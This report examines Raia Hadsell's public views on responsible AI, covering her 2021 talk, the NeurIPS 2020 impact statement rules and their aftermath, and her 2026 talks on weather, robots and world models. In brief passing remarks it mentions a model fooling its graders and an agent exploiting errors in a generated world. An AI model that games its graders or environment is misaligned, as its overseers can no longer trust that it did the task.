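# Raia Hadsell's public views on responsible AI development and safety

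## Who is Raia Hadsell, and what has she said on the record?

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, the London AI company that Google has owned since 2014. She co-leads its Frontier AI unit, whose projects include weather forecasting, robots and simulated worlds. Most of her public statements are about research into what machines can learn and what they might learn next. She has said much less about the risks of AI and its developers' responsibilities to society. Her fullest known statement on those subjects is a 2021 talk, and the main account of it is a press report.

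### From philosophy to robots

Hadsell comes from California and took her first degree in religion and philosophy at Reed College in Oregon. Her biography for *Artificial intelligence, video games and the mysteries of the mind*, a talk she gave at TEDxExeter in 2017, says she then "veered off-course (on-course?)" into computer science. She explained the move in *Find out how Dr Raia Hadsell's desire to make an impact*, an undated profile by the British innovation foundation Nesta, saying that she wanted "a big impact on the world" and work that was provable and scientific but also creative. She also liked the idea of algorithms that learn from their own observations. None of the published accounts of her career links her philosophy degree to her views on the ethics of AI.

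Hadsell did her doctorate at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Raia Hadsell*, she worked there on face recognition, on robots that learn to see outdoors and on Siamese networks. In a Siamese network, two copies of the same neural network process two inputs, such as two photographs of faces. Training makes the two outputs more similar if the photographs show the same person and less similar if they don't. Her thesis, on long-range vision for off-road robots, won an outstanding dissertation award in 2009. She then held a postdoctoral position at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute before joining the vision and robotics group at SRI International, a research institute.

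She moved to London in early 2014 to join DeepMind because she felt her interests in robotics and neural networks fitted the plans of Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Koray Kavukcuoglu and the rest of the original team. Hadsell (2026) recalled in *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini* that the company had roughly 30 to 40 people at the time.

Much of her own research there was on continual learning, which means getting one system to learn many tasks in succession. A neural network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it learned for the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hadsell worked on several remedies, and AI Engineer's conference biography, *Raia Hadsell*, describes one called elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters most important to the old task and leaves the others free to adapt to the new one. She also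 worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and applied it to navigation and robots.

Hadsell was a senior research scientist in 2017. CERN's *Hadsell, Raia*, an undated speaker page, lists her as Director of Robotics, and the 2022 version of MIT Technology Review's *Raia Hadsell* lists her as Senior Director of Research and Robotics. She has since become a vice president, with responsibilities that extend well beyond robots.

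### The Frontier AI unit

In her April 2026 talk, Hadsell said the organisation she helps to lead had about 1,200 scientists and engineers in 10 labs. Two months later she spoke at the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS) in London. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026), the organisers' write-up of that talk, describes the unit as having roughly a thousand researchers and engineers and about a hundred projects. Both headcounts are round numbers from summaries, so the difference is not evidence that the unit shrank. The unit's stated purpose is to turn early research ideas into products and future technologies.

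Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that his new job includes oversight of "Frontier AI research". Hadsell's post seems to have stayed the same. MIT Technology Review still listed her as co-leader of the unit for an event on 30 September. This is fairly weak evidence, because speaker biographies often go months without an update, but there is also no report of a new role for her.

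### Posts outside the company

The UK government named Hadsell an AI ambassador on 20 November 2025 in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, a press release about data centres, jobs and research funding. Her remit is to "champion the UK's place at the forefront of AI innovation and security". The government also appointed the economist Simon Johnson to help businesses and public services take up AI, and Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the bank Monzo, to promote start-ups. The release mentions no regulatory powers, and the stated aim of all three appointments is to maximise the benefits of AI for Britain. Hadsell has described her role as helping to connect government, academia and industry.

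Her quotation in the release is two sentences long. She looked forward to helping "unlock the transformational benefits of AI for society", and she named education, health and scientific discovery as areas where AI could improve lives. She did not mention risk or the "security" half of her remit. These omissions are weak evidence of her views, since people quoted in investment announcements rarely discuss dangers.

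She has been more involved in how researchers publish and review one another's work. She was one of four programme chairs for NeurIPS 2020, the largest AI conference. In the talk covered by VentureBeat's *DeepMind scientist calls for ethical AI as Google faces ongoing backlash*, she recounted helping to introduce the conference's ethics rules for papers. Soon afterwards she helped found *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an open journal that publishes papers continuously and reviews them transparently. It opened for submissions on 24 March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*).

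Some biographies overstate Hadsell's role at the journal TMLR. The one accompanying *Frontier of Intelligence*, her talk for a CERN academy, calls her "the founder and first Editor-in-Chief", but TMLR credits her, Kyunghyun Cho and Hugo Larochelle equally as founding editors-in-chief. TMLR announced on 12 January 2024 that Naila Murray had replaced her as an editor-in-chief.

She also sits on the boards of the Conference on Robot Learning and Women in Machine Learning, which helps early-career women attend the leading conferences. She told Nesta that the technology her field is developing will "change our world" and that women need to be part of it.

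### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Hadsell joined DeepMind to pursue AGI, according to her biographies, which do not define the term. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Gemini, Google's main family of models, is an example. A world model simulates how an environment changes, so that a person or an AI agent can act inside it. With Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for instance, a user can type a description of a place and then move through it for several minutes.

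Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep them from causing harm through misuse, error or misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones somebody's voice. Misalignment is when the system pursues something other than what its developers intended. A model that learns to fool its graders instead of doing the task is misaligned, even if nobody intended harm.

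By these definitions, Hadsell has spent her career in capabilities research. Her work can bear on safety, since a robot that keeps its old skills while it learns new ones may also be easier to predict, but none of her biographies lists safety research among her fields. Her remarks on risk are the views of a researcher and manager who builds AI systems, not technical findings about how to make them safe.

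### What survives of her public statements

Recordings are the best evidence of Hadsell's exact words, and there are several, though most are about robots. The longest, Brain Inspired's *BI 045 Raia Hadsell* (2019), runs an hour and 17 minutes and covers reinforcement learning, robots that navigate cities and the influence of neuroscience on both. In *Let's get physical*, a later DeepMind podcast, she and four colleagues discuss whether intelligence needs a body.

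DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) comes closer to the subject of risk, because part of the episode is about using AI safely in the real world. But Hadsell is one of five interviewees, and two of the others, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, were safety researchers, so a remark from the episode can't safely be attributed to her without checking who said it. Pint of Science's *Episode 10* could be misattributed in a similar way. The hosts introduce that interview by likening work with AI to work with "a clever and slightly mischievous child", and the phrase is theirs, though something she said may have prompted it.

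For other talks, the only source is an advance notice, which shows what she planned to discuss but not what she said. The abstract for *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, her invited talk at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2024, is in the third person and advertises lessons from 20 years of research on the way to AGI. MIT Technology Review's programme has a two-sentence entry for her September 2026 session, *The Industrialization of Intelligence*. The abstract for the CERN talk is slightly better evidence because it is in the first person and is probably her own text. In it she promises to discuss "the opportunities and the challenges" of frontier AI, and the challenges she lists concern the methods and results of science and the changing role of scientists.

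| Date | Occasion | What survives | Use for her exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | TEDxExeter talk (Hadsell) | Video and organiser's summary | Good, from the video |
| Undated, probably late 2010s | Profile by Nesta | Written feature | Good inside quotation marks |
| Probably 2019 | Interview with Pint of Science | Audio | Good |
| 20 August 2019 | DeepMind podcast on robots and safety | Audio | Good, once the voices are told apart |
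| 28 August 2019 | Interview with Brain Inspired | Audio | Good |
| 2021 | Talk on responsible AI (VentureBeat) | Press report | Fair, inside quotation marks only |
| Undated, after the first Covid lockdown | DeepMind podcast on robots | Audio | Good |
| 24 March 2022 | Journal launch notice (Hadsell and colleagues) | Written text | Joint text by three editors |
| 2024 | Invited talk at ICLR | Abstract | None |
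| 20 November 2025 | Statement as AI ambassador (UK government) | Written text | Good, but a prepared statement |
| Undated, after her appointment as ambassador | CERN academy talk (Hadsell) | Abstract in the first person | Fair, for her plans only |
| 9 April 2026 | AI Engineer Europe talk (Hadsell) | Video and edited summary | Good from the video, poor from the summary |
| 12 June 2026 | RAAIS talk (Air Street Press) | Edited summary | Poor, apart from two short quotations |
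| 30 September 2026 | MIT Technology Review session | Programme entry | None |

Any account of her views on risk has to rely on VentureBeat's report of the 2021 talk. It is a good source for a press report, because the reporter wrote it the same day and quoted her at length, including her answer to an audience question about Google's own conduct. But one paragraph, on how the same AI methods can have both good and dangerous uses, has no attribution and may be the reporter's own background. Her last quotation also ends with the words "regardless of Google's algorithm", which make little sense in context and could be a mishearing.

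The April 2026 talk is better documented. AI Engineer's *AIE Europe* timetable lists it for the morning of 9 April, and AI Engineer (2026) released the video on 18 April. The editor of the organiser's written summary corrected several of her spoken figures. For example, she gave one weather model a range of 15 days where the published figure is 10, and placed a hurricane of September 2023 in late 2024. Such slips are normal in a live talk and have no bearing on her opinions. But the summary is almost entirely paraphrase. For instance, it describes her approach as treating the choice of worthwhile problems as a responsibility, which may well be her idea but is in the editor's words.

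The write-up of the June talk, whose date comes from Air Street Press' *Announcing RAAIS 2026 headline speakers*, is looser. Its only direct quotations from her speech are the phrase "for free", about a gain in robot performance, and a joke about keeping dragons out of a history lesson. The piece opens with the most important thing Google DeepMind has learned "in twenty years", but DeepMind was founded in 2010. Either Hadsell misspoke or the writer confused the company's age with the length of her career. The writer also reports her "frustration" with the field's focus on language and calls her "blunt" about robotics, but these are a listener's impressions of her tone rather than a record of what she said.

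## What risks has she named, and what does she ask of researchers?

In her 2021 talk at the online Lesbians Who Tech Pride Summit, Hadsell argued that "responsible AI is a job for all". She was most concerned about risks that could lead to "bias, harm, or widening social inequity". According to VentureBeat, she saw a critical role for regulators, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers, but she was mainly interested in what scientists could do themselves. She wanted them to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers. A year earlier, she had helped make this compulsory at NeurIPS.

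### Data, algorithms and applications

Hadsell traced the problems of AI to its data, its algorithms and its applications. Data often encodes the biases and inequities of the society it comes from, and a model trained on it can make them worse. For example, a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may reject the kinds of people the company used to reject. Hadsell also said that researchers had too often compromised privacy and consent, and she blamed "the irresponsible enthusiasm of a young PhD student". That explanation doesn't account for companies, which also collect personal data on a very large scale.

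She said that the same algorithm can have very different uses, and that the one behind deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people, is also used to predict the weather. VentureBeat does not name the algorithm, but generative models fit the description. A network that can produce realistic video frames might be used to fake a politician's speech or to predict the next few frames of a rain radar map. This risk is harder to deal with than biased data, because a researcher who improves the method improves it for both uses.

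VentureBeat gives less detail about her remarks on applications. She observed that many AI researchers do fundamental work, which "can appear to be a world apart" from any real deployment. Her own work on robots was like this.

### The colleague who would not speculate

Hadsell told a story about a colleague to illustrate the resistance she had met. The colleague had written a paper on a new algorithm and, when asked about its possible future impacts, replied that a scientist, unlike an ethicist, "can't speculate about the future". Hadsell answered that the colleague had claimed in the paper that the algorithm could cure cancer, mitigate climate change and bring peace and prosperity. She admitted she might be exaggerating a bit, but thought such claims proved that the colleague could speculate.

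The argument works as a reply to this colleague, because someone who predicts great benefits from an algorithm can't also maintain that prediction is outside a scientist's job. But an author could avoid this inconsistency without discussing harms, by leaving out the benefits and describing only a method and its results. To show that researchers have a duty to discuss harms, Hadsell needs a further premise, perhaps that they share responsibility for what others do with their work. She seems to believe this, since she complained that many of them "tend to reject responsibility and accountability" for AI's effects on society, but VentureBeat does not report an argument for it.

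Harms may also be harder to foresee than benefits, because authors usually build a method for its benefits, while many harms depend on what strangers choose to do with it. Many papers also present general techniques, such as a faster way to train a network, with no particular use in mind. According to the ethics guidelines of TMLR, the journal Hadsell helped to found, real-world impact, good or bad, often comes from the combined progress of many papers and is difficult to attribute to any one of them. So if a paper is too far from practical use for its authors to predict any harm, it is also too far for them to promise benefits such as a cure for cancer.

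Researchers' competence is a bigger difficulty. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, argue that AI researchers are well placed to anticipate the applications and technical limits of their work. But judging its effects on society arguably takes expertise in ethics and social science and careful study of evidence. They point to an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks when applying to a British funding body. Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

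So the colleague was partly right. A scientist with no training in ethics can still say how a method might fail or who might misuse it, but may be a poor judge of how much damage would follow.

AI researchers disagreed about NeurIPS's new rules as soon as it announced them. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Roger Grosse of Toronto's Vector Institute predicted that the rules would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and wanted to leave social impact to researchers who specialise in it. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, called that attitude "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She thought companies turned research into products so quickly that authors needed to consider its uses in advance. Hadsell's view is closer to Raji's, but the NeurIPS rules also gave specialists a role.

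### The NeurIPS 2020 rules

Before 2020, NeurIPS gave authors no ethical guidelines, and its reviewers judged papers only on technical merit. VentureBeat credits Hadsell with initiating both the impact statement and the ethics review that year, but she shared the decision with the three other programme chairs, Maria-Florina Balcan, Hsuan-Tien Lin and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato (NeurIPS, *Organizers*, 2020). The impact statement requirement mirrored a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021).

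The process had four steps:

1. Authors added a section on the possible good and bad effects of their work, which did not count towards the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) allowed those with very theoretical papers to write that the discussion was not applicable.
2. Reviewers judged whether the section was adequate. They also flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, for instance by reinforcing unfair bias or having harm as a primary purpose. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) told them to keep their overall rating independent of any flag.
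3. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. The chairs had also appointed an ethics adviser.
4. The programme chairs made the final decision after a discussion that included the technical reviewers and the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers.

NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact section, but wrote in its call for papers that it might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues think this could cause confusion. The two rules are compatible, since the chairs could reject a paper for using a harmful dataset but not for discussing the dataset poorly in its impact section, but they gave authors little reason to write that section well.

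Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. The organisers' summary, reproduced in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), doesn't include the outcomes of the other two. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) puts the number of submissions at over 9,000, so the ethics reviewers saw roughly one paper in 700. That ratio doesn't measure how many papers raised concerns, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers.

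The organisers called the review a success. A blogger at Computational Complexity, which covers theoretical computer science, could not tell what criteria the chairs had used for the four rejections, and worried that reviewers might turn down papers because they disliked the results or the questions. The reasons were not published, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

### What the authors wrote

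In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. In 185 papers (10%), the authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers but only 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of theory papers therefore included some attempt at a statement even though the rules excused them, which modestly supports Hadsell's view that researchers can speculate when asked.

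The longest statement, which came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and few research teams can spare people for this.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors emphasised positive impacts over negative ones. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. It may understate the imbalance, because NeurIPS had suggested wording that included "negative consequences", which authors could copy without much thought.

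Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy and 6% effects on the media, such as deepfakes and fake news. Hadsell raised these subjects in her talk, although the percentages include authors who expected their work to help. The most common theme was efficiency, at 30%, which authors mostly treated as a technical benefit. Some authors didn't mention harms, and a few wrote that there were none.

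In 9% of the statements in the same study, authors said their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, authors also described their work as theoretical but named possible or indirect effects. The papers differed, but whether authors foresaw any effects probably depended partly on how hard they tried.

Authors' own accounts of writing the statements are less encouraging. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than 75% believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. Some respondents felt unqualified, one called the requirement a burden on "already overworked researchers", and another said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing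 novels." Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media, email lists and chat groups, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS authors in general.

Hadsell acknowledged the resistance, saying that she "didn't make a lot of friends" and that there were some tears. But she said some authors later told her the exercise had been valuable and had inspired new directions for research. Some of the survey's respondents also valued having to think about impact. Neither the survey nor the two studies of the statements measured how often the exercise changed anyone's research. Such a change was unlikely because, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, authors write the statement when the project is already complete.

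She also warned that the reviews could become "tick-box formalities", and called the statements "only a start". Some authors were already treating the statements as a formality in the first year. One survey respondent expected them to become "pro forma" once people could copy from earlier papers. But more examples might also help authors, since 92% of respondents said that examples would have been useful. One year is too short to show which effect would have been stronger.

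### What became of the requirement

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the new chairs said that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now had to state whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, but the discussion could appear anywhere in the paper. The checklist resembled the tick-box Hadsell had mentioned, but it improved on the old section by asking specifically about harms, which authors had tended to neglect. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, though NeurIPS allowed an extra page.

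In its main conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells authors to consider negative impacts, but does not require a separate section. Its 2023 Code of Ethics goes further than the 2020 rules in some respects. For example, it bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

Ethics review has also continued on a larger scale. According to NeurIPS, it led to one rejection in 2021. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, about 4% of submissions each year. These figures aren't comparable with the 13 papers of 2020, which had already passed a technical filter. The ethics reviewers may have less power than the organisers first intended. In 2020 a conference spokesman said that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says they advise the programme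 committee, which alone makes the decisions and rejects papers only for gross violations of the code.

The journal TMLR asks for less than NeurIPS did in 2020. A broader impact statement is optional unless the work carries "a significant risk of harm", in which case authors must describe the possible good and bad effects and discuss how to mitigate the harm. This spares researchers who do abstract work from writing empty paragraphs, but it means authors have to decide whether their work is risky before they write the statement that is meant to make them think about it. Reviewers can partly correct for this, since they also assess ethical concerns, and TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* provide for a reviewer with ethics expertise when a paper needs one.

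Under TMLR's ethics guidelines, authors should also discuss the consequences of their work "while avoiding excessive speculation". That phrase isn't evidence that Hadsell changed her mind, though the colleague in her story might have welcomed it. TMLR adapted the guidelines from a NeurIPS document by seven other people. Hadsell now sits on the journal's advisory board.

### The question about Timnit Gebru

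Attendees began posting questions about Google as soon as Hadsell started speaking. VentureBeat reports that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, the previous December. Gebru said Google fired her after she refused to withdraw research on the risks of large language models. Google later fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. One attendee asked how anybody could build a culture of accountability if the company rejected voices like Gebru's. Another acknowledged that Hadsell worked in a different part of the company but asked for her thoughts on the firing.

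Hadsell replied that she had no information or insights beyond what was public. She then said DeepMind was "really concerned" that its publications should reflect "all of the different voices" there. She added that everyone should "have the chance to speak about the ethics of AI and about risks".

In the answer VentureBeat reported, Hadsell did not say whether Google had treated Gebru fairly or whether it should have let the research stand. She also did not explain how accountability could work when an employer objects to a researcher's findings. If Gebru's account is right, Hadsell's principle would seem to count against Google, but she did not draw that conclusion. Senior employees rarely criticise their company's personnel decisions in public, so her silence is weak evidence of what she thought.

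The question reveals a gap in her argument. Her talk asked individual researchers to be open about harms, but their freedom to do so depends partly on their employers. Prunkl and colleagues make a related criticism, that the NeurIPS requirement could wrongly suggest that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work's impact. Grosse had suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish their own impact statements. Google's conduct matters a good deal because over 16% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had an author from its parent company, Alphabet.

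### Catastrophic risk and signed statements

The risks in VentureBeat's report were already causing harm in 2021 or clearly could. The report does not mention misalignment, human extinction, when AGI might arrive, a pause in development, or loss of control (people becoming unable to correct or stop an AI system). A short press report of one talk does not show what she privately thinks about these subjects.

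Two public documents address these risks more directly, but it is unconfirmed whether Hadsell signed either. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) concerns weapons that can select and attack people without a human decision. Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, but that doesn't show that any particular employee signed or agreed with it.

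## How does she relate safety to progress, and how cautious is she about robots and large models?

In 2021 Hadsell asked researchers to write about the harm their work might do. Her 2026 talks are about which problems AI should tackle next. The written summaries of them hardly mention safety, but she may have discussed it, since editors choose what to keep. The one idea about responsibility in the summaries is that building AI for people's benefit means choosing problems worth solving. The summaries also include her view that robotics is still hard, but this is not a warning.

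### Root nodes

In her April talk, Hadsell said her organisation looks for "root nodes", meaning basic unsolved problems whose solutions would open up many uses. Partners help identify these problems and then put the results into practice. The weather research, for example, began when a scientist at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, asked whether AI could predict rainfall better than physics-based models.

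Another of her examples was Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns text, sound, video and documents into lists of numbers. Related items get similar lists, so a computer can find a video that matches a written description by comparing their lists. The method is related to the Siamese networks she studied for her doctorate. The model fits her description of a root node because almost any system that looks things up could use it.

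The link between root nodes and responsibility may come partly from the company's mission, which the biography for Hadsell's CERN talk gives as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". But it also fits how she has presented her work for years. The organiser's summary of her 2017 TEDx talk describes AI as a possible tool for solving some of the world's biggest problems. In her 2024 ICLR biography, she wrote that her teams explore ideas that might address "the open questions that today's techniques cannot answer".

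Choosing a good problem settles what a system is for, while safety research studies how the system can fail or how other people could misuse it. A team that decides to forecast hurricanes has chosen well, but it still needs to know whether its model fails on storms unlike those in its training data and whether forecasters will trust the model too much.

Root nodes also make misuse harder to control, because a solution with many uses will have some its developers would not have chosen. To explain embeddings, Hadsell described how the brain recognises the actress Jennifer Aniston from her name, her picture or her voice. An AI system with the same ability could help a family sort its old videos or help a government track dissidents. Hadsell made a similar point in 2021, when she said one algorithm could serve both deepfakes and weather forecasts. That point does not appear in either written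 summary of the April talk.

Some safety problems would also be root nodes. For example, a dependable way to make AI systems do what their developers intend would make many uses possible, from household robots to medical advice. Hadsell's three examples were embeddings, weather forecasting and world models. YouTube Research's *Frontier AI and the Future of Intelligence* (2026), a summary on a personal website, quotes her as saying that the theme was "things that are not directly language models", so she wasn't ranking the most important problems in AI.

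### Forecasting rare disasters

Weather forecasting is Hadsell's most detailed example of a problem worth solving. Google DeepMind's GraphCast model was trained on about four decades of global weather data. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, then uses that prediction to make the next. Hadsell says GraphCast accurately predicted where Hurricane Lee would reach land in Nova Scotia nine days ahead, while the best physics-based models did so six days ahead. Three more days could make a large difference to an evacuation, though this was only one storm.

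GraphCast produces a single forecast. This is a serious limitation because "the weather is fundamentally chaotic", a statement YouTube Research attributes to Hadsell. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until forecasts that began almost identically differ widely. A later model, GenCast, therefore produces a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. Suppose 45 of 50 forecasts show a hurricane heading out to sea and five show it hitting a city. A single best forecast would show the city to be safe, but the ensemble gives it roughly a 10% chance of disaster, which may be enough to justify preparing. Hadsell wanted forecasts to cover these less likely outcomes because they can be severe.

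GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, or about 1,283. Each target combined a quantity, such as temperature at a certain height, with a length of time ahead. The developers trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and tested it on 2019. The result doesn't mean that 97.2% of GenCast's forecasts were right, and it doesn't directly measure how well GenCast predicts rare disasters. Each 15-day forecast in the ensemble takes about eight minutes on one of Google's chips, which is fast enough to make large ensembles practical.

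Hadsell then described FGN, a newer model that learns to predict cyclones directly, including their paths and wind speeds. Older methods predict the weather in general and then search the results for cyclones. According to YouTube Research, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center in June 2025 to bring FGN into the center's forecasting. FGN produces 50 possible tracks for each storm, and its five-day track error was about 140 kilometres smaller than that of the European ensemble.

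People at the center still decide what to forecast. Forecasters who overrule a good model may make the forecast worse, but they are also best placed to catch a bad error. Hadsell said the center had already used the model and was enthusiastic about it, and that she hoped for worldwide adoption. Neither summary includes her opinion on how far forecasters should rely on it.

This is the part of the 2026 talks most concerned with preventing harm, but the harm comes from hurricanes, and AI is used to protect against it. Her interest in unlikely, severe outcomes would naturally extend to the risks of AI itself, where a small chance of a very bad result may also justify preparation. The summaries do not show her making that connection.

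### Robots are still hard

Hadsell has worked on robots for more than a decade. According to Air Street Press, she said in her June talk that the difficulty in robotics comes from how hardware, software and understanding interact. The goal is a general-purpose machine that can take on any task a person can do.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, which Hadsell compared to a brain and a spine. The "brain", which was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 at the time, interprets the scene and plans. The "spine", a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and the planner's instructions into movements, so the planner doesn't have to handle fast, fine motor control. Some tasks require more than spatial understanding. For Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to read a small gauge, the planner had to call a tool that magnified the dial and then work out the reading.

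Hadsell called efficient learning the frontier of robotics. Language models can learn from the enormous amount of text people have written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. People can record data by controlling robots remotely, but this is expensive and covers a narrow range of tasks. Physics simulators also provide data. Learning directly from internet video would be the most valuable. World models can now generate new examples of robots interacting with objects, which Hadsell said people can't tell from records of real robots. Data from one type of robot can also help to train another.

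A generated video could look real and still be wrong about how heavy a pan is or how easily a wet glass slips, and a robot might learn the mistake. But generated scenes could also make robots safer, since a robot can practise around simulated people without hurting anyone. Researchers have used generated video to predict when Gemini Robotics models would behave unsafely. Hadsell, though, stressed the benefits of more training data and better performance.

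Hadsell's remarks seem to be a judgement of technical difficulty rather than a warning about harm, because every difficulty in the June summary would disappear if robots learned quickly and handled objects as deftly as people do. A worry about harm might then grow, because a strong and skilful robot could do more damage if somebody gave it a malicious instruction. The two concerns do overlap, since a clumsy robot can injure somebody, and making it more reliable will often make it safer too.

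Her earlier statements on robots are mostly similar. Robohub published the abstract of a talk she gave as DeepMind's Director of Robotics, on learning in "more complex, constrained, and real-world settings". Safety may have been one of the constraints, because a robot that learns by trial and error will make errors near people and furniture, but the phrase is too general to count as a warning.

Her two August 2019 interviews, with the DeepMind podcast and Brain Inspired, are the most likely places to find something more specific. Their published notes don't quote her on robot safety, so anything she said about it would be in the audio.

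Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025) reports that in 2021 DeepMind's "robotics chief" said robotics was 10 years behind the rest of AI, partly because data was hard to gather. This may have been Hadsell, who led robotics at DeepMind around that time, but Semafor gives only the job title. If it was, she was explaining why progress was slow rather than arguing that it should be.

### The company's safety measures for robots

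Google DeepMind has published much more on robot safety than Hadsell is known to have said. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a layered approach that combines traditional physical safety measures with safeguards in the AI models. Hadsell isn't among the many contributors and four leaders thanked in the announcement, so these measures are best treated as the company's position, not hers.

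The newer planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, detects people and can stop a robot if somebody comes too close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. It did better than its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people. The company also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

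Hansen and Xu give exact figures for two abilities that bear on safety less directly:

| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress | Sort video frames into five stages of a task | 57.4% correct |
| Finding the right moment | Identify when a key event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee | 91.3% correct, with an average error of 0.96 seconds |

The model's 57.4% accuracy was well above the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five stages, and higher than the competing models' scores. But it still misjudged the stage in more than four frames out of ten. An error of about a second may be harmless when a robot is folding clothes, but not when it is pouring boiling water.

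Google DeepMind's warnings are stricter than its announcements might suggest. Parada says a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work alongside people is stopping when somebody comes too close. But on its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. A factory that used the model near its staff would therefore still need independent protection, such as an emergency stop.

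In November the company released an updated vision-language-action model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) says one aim is safer operation in unpredictable surroundings.

Outside observers share Hadsell's view of the difficulty. *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, The Next Web's article on Gemini Robotics 2, concluded that humanoids were still far from ready for the home, despite impressive demonstrations.

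### World models and AGI

In her June talk, Hadsell also explained why Google DeepMind sees world models as central to reaching AGI. An AI agent learns by acting in an environment, and it eventually has little left to learn from a fixed one, such as a video game. A world model can continually produce new places and situations, so the agent can keep learning. Air Street Press attributes the claim about AGI to the company, though Hadsell presented it and seems to agree with it.

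The argument depends on whether skills learned in generated worlds carry over to the real one. Genie 3 stays consistent for only a few minutes, so agents can use it to practise short tasks such as crossing a room, but not long ones such as running a business. In April Hadsell demonstrated its memory in an origami world, where she could run in one direction for a minute, then return and find the starting point unchanged. She also described the limits of earlier versions, such as worlds that lasted a few seconds or responded too slowly. These limits are all technical, and overcoming them would bring more capable agents sooner.

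An argument for caution would also have to address how the agents themselves behave. For example, an agent might learn to exploit errors in a generated world instead of doing the task, and then behave unpredictably outside that world. Google DeepMind discussed the dangers of AGI separately in a 2025 paper, but the summaries of Hadsell's talks don't report her views on those dangers.

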